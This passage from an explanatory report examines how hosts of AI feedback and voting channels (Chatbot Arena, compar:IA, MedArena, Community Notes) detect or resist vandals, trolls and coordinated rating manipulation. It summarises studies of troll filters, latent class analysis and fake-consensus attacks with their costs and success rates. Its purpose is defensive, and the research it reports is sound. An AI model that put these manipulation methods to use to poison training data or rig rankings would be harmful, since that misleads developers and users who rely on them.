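Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, measured both effects on 136 wikis hosted by Wikia. All of them had suddenly stopped accepting edits from people who weren't logged in. They compared each wiki's activity just before and just after the change, allowing for existing trends.

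When a typical wiki began requiring an account to edit, the number of edits later undone fell from 44 a week to 10, and the number that survived fell from 617 to 409. The share of bad edits fell from 6.7% to 2.4%, but the wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided. People who already had accounts also contributed less, possibly because edits from people without accounts had been prompting them to join in.

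These numbers measure quality only roughly, since an edit can survive because nobody noticed a mistake. The wikis had also chosen to require accounts, and on more than a third of them the number of surviving edits rose. Even so, the average loss was large. Requiring accounts may have done the wikis more harm than good, since anyone can undo a bad edit there. But a developer who can't easily remove a false rating from a trained model might reasonably prefer fewer, cleaner entries.

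### Checks on newer channels

Recent voting sites differ widely in whom they admit. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where only clinicians can compare models' answers to medical questions. They log in through Doximity, a network for medical professionals, or enter their US provider number, which the site checks automatically. Clinicians from other countries must give credentials, but the site doesn't verify them. A provider number isn't secret, so checking that it exists wouldn't stop a person from using someone else's.

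Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes. That is a small number, but the host knows much more about its voters than the hosts of most arenas do. For example, 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. Expert voters may still not choose the most accurate answer. When clinicians explained their choices, about a third mentioned depth and detail, and only about a fifth mentioned accuracy.

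The French government's arena opened in October 2024 and expanded to other languages in November 2025. According to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), visitors need only tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. It collects no information about voters' age, job or education, so its staff can't correct for over- or under-represented groups. It also keeps only short-term session identifiers, which makes it hard to recognise someone who comes back every day to vote for the same model.

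compar:IA also lets visitors choose which two models will compete. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), 19% of the votes for a clear winner came from such contests. The site still hides which model wrote which answer, but someone promoting a model no longer has to wait for it to appear. In the simulated attack that moved Gemini from second to first on Chatbot Arena, the attacker had to enter about 65 contests for each vote on the target. A host can avoid this weakness by leaving votes on chosen pairs out of the ranking.

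Other hosts let the public vote, but under certain conditions. *SciArena* (2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific research that began with 102 recruited researchers. Anyone can now use it, but a vote counts only if the user has agreed to the terms and passed a check for abnormal behaviour. The host can compare the public's votes with those of the recruited researchers. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a site for comparing AI-generated 3D models, where voters need an account with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

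| Channel | Who can vote | Main checks | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedArena | Clinicians | Provider number or Doximity login | 1,571 votes |
| SciArena | Researchers at first, then anyone | Consent, check for abnormal behaviour | 20,832 votes from the first group |
| 3D Arena | Anyone with a Hugging Face account | Login, check for abnormal voting | 8,096 users |
| compar:IA | Anyone | Consent, filter for personal data | Over 250,000 votes |

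There are far fewer clinicians than French speakers, and schools and universities use compar:IA widely, so the difference in size between MedArena and compar:IA doesn't show how much identity checks shrink a dataset. But a host that restricts a channel to verified experts should expect a small dataset.

### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how much one person can submit in a given time. OpenAssistant allowed each volunteer at most eight unfinished tasks within five minutes, which would stop a simple program from claiming hundreds of tasks at once. It didn't limit how many tasks a volunteer could finish, so a few enthusiasts could still supply a large share of the data.

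A cap on total contributions reduces that problem, but it also discards honest votes. On the imaginary voting site where 50 enthusiasts cast 6,000 of the 10,000 votes, a cap of 20 votes each would leave them with 1,000, and the host would lose 5,000 honest votes. If nobody else reached the cap, support for long answers would fall from 64% to 48%, closer to the 42% the host would get by counting everyone equally.

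Limits are less reliable without accounts. A host that limits votes by internet address may block a class of schoolchildren who share one connection, while an attacker with many addresses can keep voting.

### Questions with known answers

A host can mix in questions whose answers it already knows. For example, the library could ask contributors when it opens on Saturdays, and ignore corrections from people who repeatedly get such questions wrong. This catches careless people and programs that answer at random, but it misses Marek if he answers the test questions honestly and lies about everything else. It also misses someone who gets the answers from a chatbot.

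A higher pass mark keeps out more guessers but also rejects more careful people. Suppose the test has five questions with two possible answers each. If the host requires five correct answers, a guesser has a 3% chance of passing, and a careful person who answers each question correctly 95% of the time has a 77% chance. If the host allows one mistake, those chances rise to 19% and 98%.

Test questions take up contributors' time, and someone has to replace them as people learn the answers. They also don't suit a channel where most people give a single rating and leave. On matters of taste, the host may have no right answer to test against and may exclude people for unusual opinions.

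### Trial periods and review before publication

During a trial period, a newcomer's entries count for less or wait for approval. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that had introduced an approval system. Readers continued to see the last approved version of an article until a trusted editor had checked a newcomer's changes. Newcomers with accounts became trusted automatically after meeting a standard set by each edition, but people without accounts never became trusted.

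The system kept readers from seeing most bad edits by newcomers and people without accounts, but it didn't noticeably improve the edits people submitted. People without accounts may have contributed less, but that result wasn't statistically significant after Tran and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. Newcomers were only slightly less likely to return. The study could have missed moderate effects, so it is stronger evidence against severe harm than against smaller harms.

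The delay depended on how many people were available to review. The German edition had almost 20,000 people with reviewing rights, and half of the edits by people without accounts were approved or rejected within two hours. The Russian edition had 2,422, and the median delay was more than 13 days.

A delay matters less when a developer won't train on the data for weeks. The library could show Joan her own entry immediately but keep it out of Friday's training run until someone had checked the late fee against the sign on the desk. In a live chat, even two hours would be too long, because the viewer's explanation of why Claude Opus 4 couldn't create its store would have been of little use by the time a reviewer approved it.

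A trial period also fails to stop people who are willing to wait. The peptide sellers' helpers on Reddit had long, respectable histories, and the teenager who filled Scots Wikipedia with false Scots would have passed a test based on the number of edits.

### Copies, logs and moderators

Checks make mistakes, so a host also needs ways to undo them. One way is to keep the raw data separate from a cleaned copy. OpenAssistant's recommended file contains 88,838 messages from finished conversations, without spam or deleted messages. Another file contains all 161,443 messages, including those from conversations the project abandoned because of their low quality. Researchers can use the full file to try a different cleaning method, but a developer can also download it by mistake.

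Raw data can put contributors' privacy at risk. compar:IA uses a language model to look for personal information, and removes the whole conversation and its votes if the model finds any. This excludes about 5% of conversations from the public version. The host keeps the raw version for approved researchers, so it still has to protect the personal information in it.

A change log like Wikipedia's lets a host find and reverse everything a vandal has done, but it doesn't prevent vandalism or show which version is true. It also has to link entries to people, and compar:IA avoids collecting that kind of information.

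A host also needs moderators to use these records. Naming the moderators gives people like Tom somewhere to take a complaint. In OpenAssistant's survey, 59% of the 270 respondents agreed that they could always ask the community and moderators for help, and about 10% disagreed. Moderators give up their time and have to read the worst material. They can also be wrong, as was the Scots Wikipedia editor, who had become an administrator, so a host should log moderators' decisions too and let someone else review them.

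### Wikipedia's Article Feedback Tool

Reviewing can become too much work even for Wikipedia's volunteer editors. From 2011, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, tested a box where readers could comment on an article without editing it. Editors could mark a comment as useful, resolve it or hide it. At its peak, the box was on more than 400,000 English articles.

*Article Feedback tool faces community resistance* (The ed17, 2013) reported that Wikipedia readers submitted an average of 4,100 posts a day through the tool, and editors moderated fewer than 10% of them. The Wikimedia Foundation expected over 30,000 a day if it put the feedback box on every article. Oliver Keyes, who represented the project to editors, admitted that editors probably couldn't deal with all of them. He argued that Wikipedia had always accepted some bad edits to stay open, and could accept some bad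 comments for the same reason.

Estimates of how many comments were useful varied widely. The Foundation had 18 editors judge a sample, with two judging each comment. At least one editor found the comment useful in 66% of cases, and both did in 39%. These editors had volunteered and had all handled feedback before, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to it. Another editor, in a much rougher check, found about 10% useful.

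The Wikimedia Foundation's *Article feedback/Version 5/Report* states that editors in the English, French and German trials marked an average of 12% of posts as useful, 17% as inappropriate and 46% as needing no action. These shares depend heavily on how many comments editors reviewed. English editors never reviewed about 560,000 of their 672,000 comments. They featured or resolved about 65,000, or about 10% of all comments but more than half of those they reviewed.

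French editors reviewed three-quarters of their 223,000 comments and featured or resolved 15% of those. The French figure is probably the better guide, because the English editors may have picked out the good comments and ignored the rest.

In early 2013, about 63% of the English Wikipedia editors in a discussion opposed wide use of the feedback box. According to the Signpost's *Technology report* (2013), the Wikimedia Foundation then abandoned the full rollout and limited the box to articles where editors had asked for it. Some opponents switched it off on thousands of articles. German editors also voted against it, and the Foundation removed it from the English and French sites in March 2014.

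The main reason was that most editors didn't think the comments were worth the work of moderating them. The Foundation's own review included the lesson "Nobody likes a pile of homework". The Foundation also lacked the staff to improve the tool, which was slowing down the site. Readers were much happier with the tool, and 70% of survey respondents said they liked it. The Foundation complained that a few hundred editors had decided the matter for hundreds of millions of readers, but the work of reading the comments would have fallen to those editors.

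An AI developer can avoid this work by having a program learn from every comment automatically, but then nobody reads the bad comments before they affect the model.

### Closing the channel

Closing a channel stops both new vandalism and useful contributions. In June 2005, the *Los Angeles Times* invited readers to rewrite an editorial about the Iraq war on its website. Many people joined in, including Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, but the newspaper shut the page after two days because someone kept adding obscene pictures.

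Closing a channel doesn't remove what people have already submitted, and it may leave other routes open. The AI Village's agents continued to receive emails from strangers after viewers lost access to the chat.

Hosts can often avoid closing the whole channel. The library could have left its feedback page open and cancelled one Friday's training run to give its staff a week to read ten people's entries.

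## Statistical methods for finding bad contributions

The library's staff can read ten people's entries in a week, but a large channel collects hundreds of thousands of ratings, too many for anyone to read, so its host needs software to identify suspect entries. The software can compare an entry with the same contributor's other entries, with other people's ratings of the same item, or with the views of people on the other side of a dispute. These comparisons measure disagreement but not the reasons for it, so the software may flag an honest dissenter as a vandal.

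### Judging contributors by their record

Someone who submits one false label has often submitted others. Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix to see whether a filter could use this pattern. In SafetyMix, simulated contributors each submit about ten short messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and a program learns from the labels to recognise offensive language. Half of the contributors are trolls. The team took the messages from an existing collection with reliable labels, so they knew which of the contributors' labels were false.

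The simplest filter checks each entry separately. It divides the entries into several groups, trains a model on all the groups but one, and has the model label the messages in the remaining group. After doing this for every group, it removes each entry whose label differs from the model's. A stricter filter also counts how often each contributor disagrees with the model. It removes every entry from contributors who disagree too often, and only the mismatched entries from everyone else.

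With no trolls and no filter, the program had an error rate of 4%, compared with 50% for guessing. When half the contributors were ordinary trolls, the rate rose to 31%. Filtering by entry reduced it to 19%, and filtering by contributor and entry reduced it to 12%.

| Type of troll | What the troll does | Error with no filter | Filter by entry | Filter by contributor and entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
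| Ordinary | Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Master | Does the same with messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 18% | 11% |
| Lazy | Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Gaslight | Submits only veiled offensive messages and marks them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

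Even a perfect filter would have left an 8% error rate against ordinary trolls, because removing their entries leaves less data to learn from. The real filters also removed good entries. Against ordinary trolls, the stricter one caught 83% of the bad entries, but only 54% of the entries it removed were bad.

Throwing out everything a person submitted is harsh, since even a troll labels some messages correctly. Ju and colleagues therefore tried a score that combines each entry with its contributor's record:

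score = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the contributor's other entries)

- f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the contributor's label for message x.
- g is the average of f over the contributor's other entries.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the entry itself counts.

The filter removes any entry that scores below a cutoff. Suppose α and the cutoff are both 0.5, and the model gives a label a probability of 0.4. If the contributor's other entries average 0.9, the entry scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and the filter keeps it. If they average 0.2, the same entry scores 0.30, and the filter removes it.

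This score reduced the error rate against ordinary trolls to 15%, slightly worse than the stricter filter. But it didn't raise the error rate when everyone was honest, whereas the stricter filter raised it from 4% to 5%. A host that expects few vandals might reasonably prefer this score.

Every method that removed or reversed suspicious entries raised the error rate against gaslight trolls from 21% to between 28% and 38%. The only method that didn't raise it kept all the entries and trained on a blend of each contributor's label and the model's own prediction. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters did poorly partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of veiled insults. If so, the models that checked the labels had learned from the trolls that such insults are safe. The filter that judged entries one by one caught only 12% of the trolls' entries, and 71% of the entries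 it removed were good. The lack of correct examples can't be the whole explanation, because a filter that removed only whole contributors took out nothing but trolls' entries and still had the highest error rate, 38%.

Ju and colleagues also tested the score on real messages to BlenderBot 3 that crowdworkers had judged good or bad. Visitors hadn't labelled these messages, so the researchers used an existing offensive-language detector in place of f. The score found bad messages more accurately when it included the visitor's other messages. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and an offensive-language detector would still miss polite vandalism.

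These methods also need several entries from each person and a way to connect them. Someone who presses thumbs-down once has no record to check, and neither does an attacker who submits each false rating from a new account.

### When most of the raters are lying

A filter that relies on the consensus can fail when trolls form the consensus. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, borrowed a solution from essay marking, where several examiners, some stricter than others, grade the same essay. Several people rate each item, and latent class analysis estimates how each person's ratings relate to everyone else's.

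Suppose Ruth, Joan and Marek label five of the library chatbot's answers, and each of them skips some.

| Answer | Ruth | Joan | Marek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | – | Wrong |
| 2 | – | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Right | – |
| 4 | Wrong | – | Right |
| 5 | – | Wrong | Right |

Ruth and Joan agree on the one answer they both labelled, and Marek contradicts one of them every time, so the answers fall into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. We can't tell from the labels alone which group is correct. Marek may be lying, or he may be the only one of the three who read the sign on the desk.

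Ilagan settles this by assuming that any decent chatbot should say something safe more than half the time. People in the experiments labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and the method treated the larger group of messages as the safe one. If we assume that most of the library chatbot's answers are right, the larger group of answers is the correct one and Marek is the troll. His labels then become useful, because if he alone calls a sixth answer wrong, it's probably right.

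Real ratings are less tidy, so the method works with probabilities. It starts with a rough guess about which group each item belongs to, then estimates how often each person uses each label in each group. It uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. The probability that an item belongs to group A is

P(A) = a / (a + b)

where a is the share of all items that are in group A, multiplied by the probability of each label the item received if it is in A, and b is the same calculation for group B.

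In an illustration with made-up numbers, Ilagan puts 70% of messages in group A and the rest in group B. One user calls 65% of the messages in group A unsafe, but only 27% of those in group B. If A is the safe group, this user is a troll. When the troll calls a message unsafe, the probability that it is safe rises from 70% to (0.7 × 0.65) / (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.27) ≈ 85%. A second user calls 91% of group A safe and only 14% of group B. If this user calls the same message safe, the probability rises to 97%.

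Ilagan tested latent class analysis with 200 messages and 50 simulated users. Five randomly chosen users labelled each message, and the honest ones made mistakes 5% of the time. In the most extreme test, 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. At these rates, a majority vote would get only about 2% of the messages right, but latent class analysis recovered the correct labels with high accuracy.

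It did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote, when the same share of users chose 95% of their labels at random. Once the method identifies a consistent liar, that person's labels are as informative as an honest person's, but random labels contain no information.

The method will get most of the labels backwards if its assumption about the larger group is wrong for a batch of data. Ilagan warns that this could happen in a small batch. It could also happen on a feedback page where people mainly label answers that annoyed them, because most of the labelled answers might then be wrong. A host can reduce that risk by choosing at random which answers people label, as Ilagan did.

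The method also requires five people to label each message instead of one, and they may have to read parts of strangers' conversations. There must be at least twice as many items as raters, and the method can't include anyone who has given every item the same label. That rule would exclude a troll who marks everything safe, but also some honest people. If 10% of messages are unsafe, about one in eight people who label 20 messages will see no unsafe ones and correctly mark them all safe.

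Ilagan's method needs little computing. Its 8,000 simulations took about 2.2 hours without the specialised processors that language models need. A direct comparison with Ju and colleagues' filters would have taken more computing than Ilagan could afford, so we don't know which would work better on the same data.

### Giving contested votes less weight

A host may not want to discard an item just because people disagree about it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of preference tuning that learns less from contested votes. The method uses data in which several annotators have compared the same two answers.

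The method first estimates everyone's reliability and the true result of each comparison together, much as latent class analysis does. The result can be a win for either answer or a tie. An annotator's reliability is the probability that they give the correct result, averaged over those three possibilities. The method drops the comparisons it considers ties, then gives each remaining one a weight:

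H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

P is the share of non-tie votes for one answer, with each vote counted in proportion to the annotator's reliability. H measures disagreement, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, and λ controls how much the weights differ. The weight multiplies the comparison's loss in direct preference optimization (DPO).

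Suppose λ is 1 and five equally reliable annotators vote. A 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The unanimous vote therefore counts about 1.7 times as much, whereas ordinary DPO would treat the two results identically. Even a close vote keeps a weight of at least 0.5.

The results were mixed. Huang and colleagues trained two small models on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. On ArenaHard, the AI-judged test that came up in the dispute over Arena, a Llama model's win rate was 43.7% with ordinary DPO and 46.6% with the new method. But a Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had worked badly. In one such case, on another test, the model scored 31.6% before any preference tuning, 12.3% after ordinary training, and 25.6% with the new method.

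The reliability estimates seem to matter more than the weights. The Llama model scored 45.4% without the weights but 42.5% without the reliability estimates, slightly worse than with ordinary DPO. The estimates also raised the share of comparisons that the method discarded as ties from 12% to 29%, so much of the benefit may come from leaving out unclear cases.

This method probably wouldn't work as well on an open channel. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with extremely low reliability scores had labelled very few items, so the method couldn't judge them properly. Most visitors to a public website might also contribute too little to be judged. The datasets also came from recruited annotators, whose disagreements were presumably sincere, so the results don't show how well the method resists vandals.

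### Requiring agreement from both sides

A large group can outvote everyone else even if its members vote honestly. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, tries to prevent this by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can study how well the method works. Meta uses the same basic method.

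Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that predicts how a person will rate a note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average tendency of all ratings to be favourable.
- i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, as a positive or negative number.
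- f_n is the viewpoint the note appeals to, on the same scale.

The software looks for the values that best match all the past ratings, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. It has no information about anyone's politics, but the viewpoint scale usually corresponds to left and right. X shows a note only if i_n is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that f_n must be between −0.5 and 0.5, so that the note doesn't lean too far towards one side.

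The software also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for f_n, so if a note's support could come from either its quality or its appeal to one side, the software mostly attributes it to the appeal. The table shows my-side and other-side support in a simple case, calculated from the formula with μ at 0.17, equally generous raters, and viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8.

| Ratings | i_n | Does X show the note? |
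|---|---|---|
| Only one side rates the note, and everyone finds it helpful | 0.19 | No |
| Both sides rate it equally often, and only one finds it helpful | 0.29 | No |
| Both sides rate it equally often, and everyone finds it helpful | 0.72 | Yes |

More votes from the same side would hardly change the 0.19, so a group can't promote a note just by being large and unanimous.

But requiring agreement delays notes and keeps most of them hidden. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, X rated 7.9% helpful, while 88.1% still needed more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a helpful note appeared. Agreement between opponents is also an imperfect test of accuracy, because an accurate note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

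### Can a group fake agreement?

The software estimates people's viewpoints only from their past ratings. Selvam and colleagues found that a coordinated group could create a false consensus by using accounts that appeared to disagree with each other. They simulated the attack on real data without changing anything on X. With fewer than ten added ratings, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness scores could pass the 0.40 threshold, as could up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold. No note with a score under −0.05 could pass with so few, so the attack works best on notes that already have some support.

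They estimate the cost at about $30 a note, nearly all of it for keeping ten accounts with verified phone numbers. This estimate covers only the central formula. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. Detecting similar accounts should be the most useful of these, especially if a group uses the same accounts repeatedly. If a false note does appear, it will also attract new ratings, which may remove it.

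X has since added another safeguard, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X asked people to give and holds the note back if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. This makes the attack harder because a group can't choose which notes X asks its members to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts. That figure comes from their cost formula, not from an attack on the new system. Most of the team works or has worked for X's owner, xAI.

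Truong and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which people rate helpful notes as unhelpful to keep them hidden. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, the system published only unhelpful notes. When about 20% targeted only notes that leaned one way, they hid all the helpful notes on that side and barely affected the others.

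X's code includes a filter for such people, which drops raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the final outcomes. It worked well while bad raters were rare. Once they reached about 12%, they changed the outcomes, and the filter could no longer detect them. Ilagan saw the same weakness in filters that rely on consensus.

Those percentages are high for a site as large as X, where 12% of the 1.15 million raters in Truong and colleagues' data would be about 138,000 people. Their results are better evidence about a small channel, where a dozen determined people among a hundred contributors could have the same effect. They also found that in most simulations where everyone was honest, about 40% or more of helpful notes stayed hidden. The figure was 1.3% when every rater rated every note, so a shortage of ratings seems to be a large part of the problem.

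Manipulation of Community Notes isn't confined to simulations. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the publication's investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation there.

### Faster notes and AI writers

X has been trying to make the system faster. After critics complained about slow notes, it began testing a new way to combine ratings in November 2025, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In July 2026, Elon Musk said X would message anyone who had interacted with a post that later received a correction. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) also quotes a study of 237,180 posts with notes and their reposts, which found that notes often arrive after a post has spread most widely.

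Indicator has reported that eight bots write half of all Community Notes on X. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes a feature in which an AI model drafts a note on request and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions. Outside developers can also connect their own AI writers.

*Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI writers have to earn admission, and that the number of notes they may propose depends on how often their earlier notes succeeded. People still decide which notes X shows, but ratings remain scarce because a bot can write notes far faster than volunteers can judge them. X therefore also uses software to reject weak notes before they take up volunteers' time.

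### Dissent that looks like vandalism

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they can remove honest minorities along with vandals. This can happen with Ju and colleagues' score. Suppose a contributor labels ten messages, and the model gives six of the labels a probability of 0.9 each. The other four messages contain slang that is friendly where the contributor lives, but the model has learned from everyone else's labels that it is offensive. The contributor marks these four messages safe, and the model gives each of those labels a probability of 0.1.

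With α at 0.5, the six ordinary entries score 0.72 and the four slang entries score 0.37. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps the six entries that taught the model nothing new and removes the four that could have corrected it. A part-time troll who mislabelled the same four messages on purpose would get the same scores, so no cutoff can distinguish the two people.

Filtering by consistency compares people with themselves instead of with the majority, which might seem fairer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's ratings.) They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings,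 and then dropped the less consistent half of the annotators.

Filtering out the less consistent annotators reportedly changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. A host that used this filter would therefore make its model stricter, perhaps without realising it.

The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect. The paper's appendix describes simulations that repeatedly drew five annotators for each request. The verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half voted. The 18.6% figure may combine these two counts, in which case dropping the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

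The measure of consistency is also questionable. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm low and a dangerous one high will have varied ratings within that theme. The filter may count this as inconsistency, although the person has made a careful distinction.

Some of the inconsistency was certainly real. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators ranged gradually from consistent to inconsistent, with no separate group of bad ones, so any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. Age, politics and other traits barely predicted where people fell in this range. The study also does not show whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model, so it is evidence that the choice of filter matters, not that filtering is wrong.

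### When a host may overrule dissenters

Whether a host should remove a dissenter's ratings depends on why it asked for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. A developer may want annotators to apply the developer's own standards to more cases than it has time to judge. It may want evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or it may give annotators, as representatives of the public, the authority to decide how the model should behave.

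OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mostly fits the first description. The researchers said they were training the model to match their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it would make no sense for a host that wanted to know what the public thinks. In a study from the same year, Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and didn't select them by agreement.

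Coyne's distinction applies to the library example. When visitors disagree about the late fee, the staff can check the sign and discard the wrong answers, even sincere ones. But every honest rating of whether the chatbot is too chatty is part of what the library wants to know, so filtering out the minority would remove opinions it is trying to collect.

An open channel doesn't have to count every vote. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public, and people who happen to visit a website are neither. Even annotators with authority must give a reasonable reading of the question, which rules out votes meant only to raise a model's ranking.

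### Keeping disagreement in the data

A host can avoid some of these decisions by recording the whole range of ratings instead of a single verdict. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) point out that two policies might each have 60% approval even though people feel strongly about one and hardly care about the other. A model trained only on the majority's verdict can't learn this difference.

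Recording the full range needs more ratings, but a trained model may reduce the number required. Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, then used the answers of up to 20 people to predict the spread of answers among the other 19. With ratings on a five-point scale, a trained model needed answers from about 44% fewer people to predict as well as a method based on simple averaging. With only two possible answers, the model had almost no advantage, so a host that collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would gain little from using it.

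Keeping disagreement in the data also keeps the vandals' ratings. A host can still check for signs unrelated to opinion, such as one person voting hundreds of times in a day or many accounts sharing an address. An honest minority is less likely to trigger these checks, though the surge of sincere votes on the Arabic speech leaderboard shows that it can happen.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the questions, with at least 20 others in between, to see whether people give the same answers twice. They estimate that this would add $250 to a job with a $5,000 budget. The test is fairer than comparing ratings of different requests, since a careful person has no reason to change a rating when the question is identical. But it needs at least 15 to 20 repeated questions per person, so it suits regular contributors better than passing visitors.

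A host can also run the calculation with and without a filter and compare the results before training on either. In the PluriHarms simulations, keeping only the more consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests, few enough for one person to read in a few minutes.
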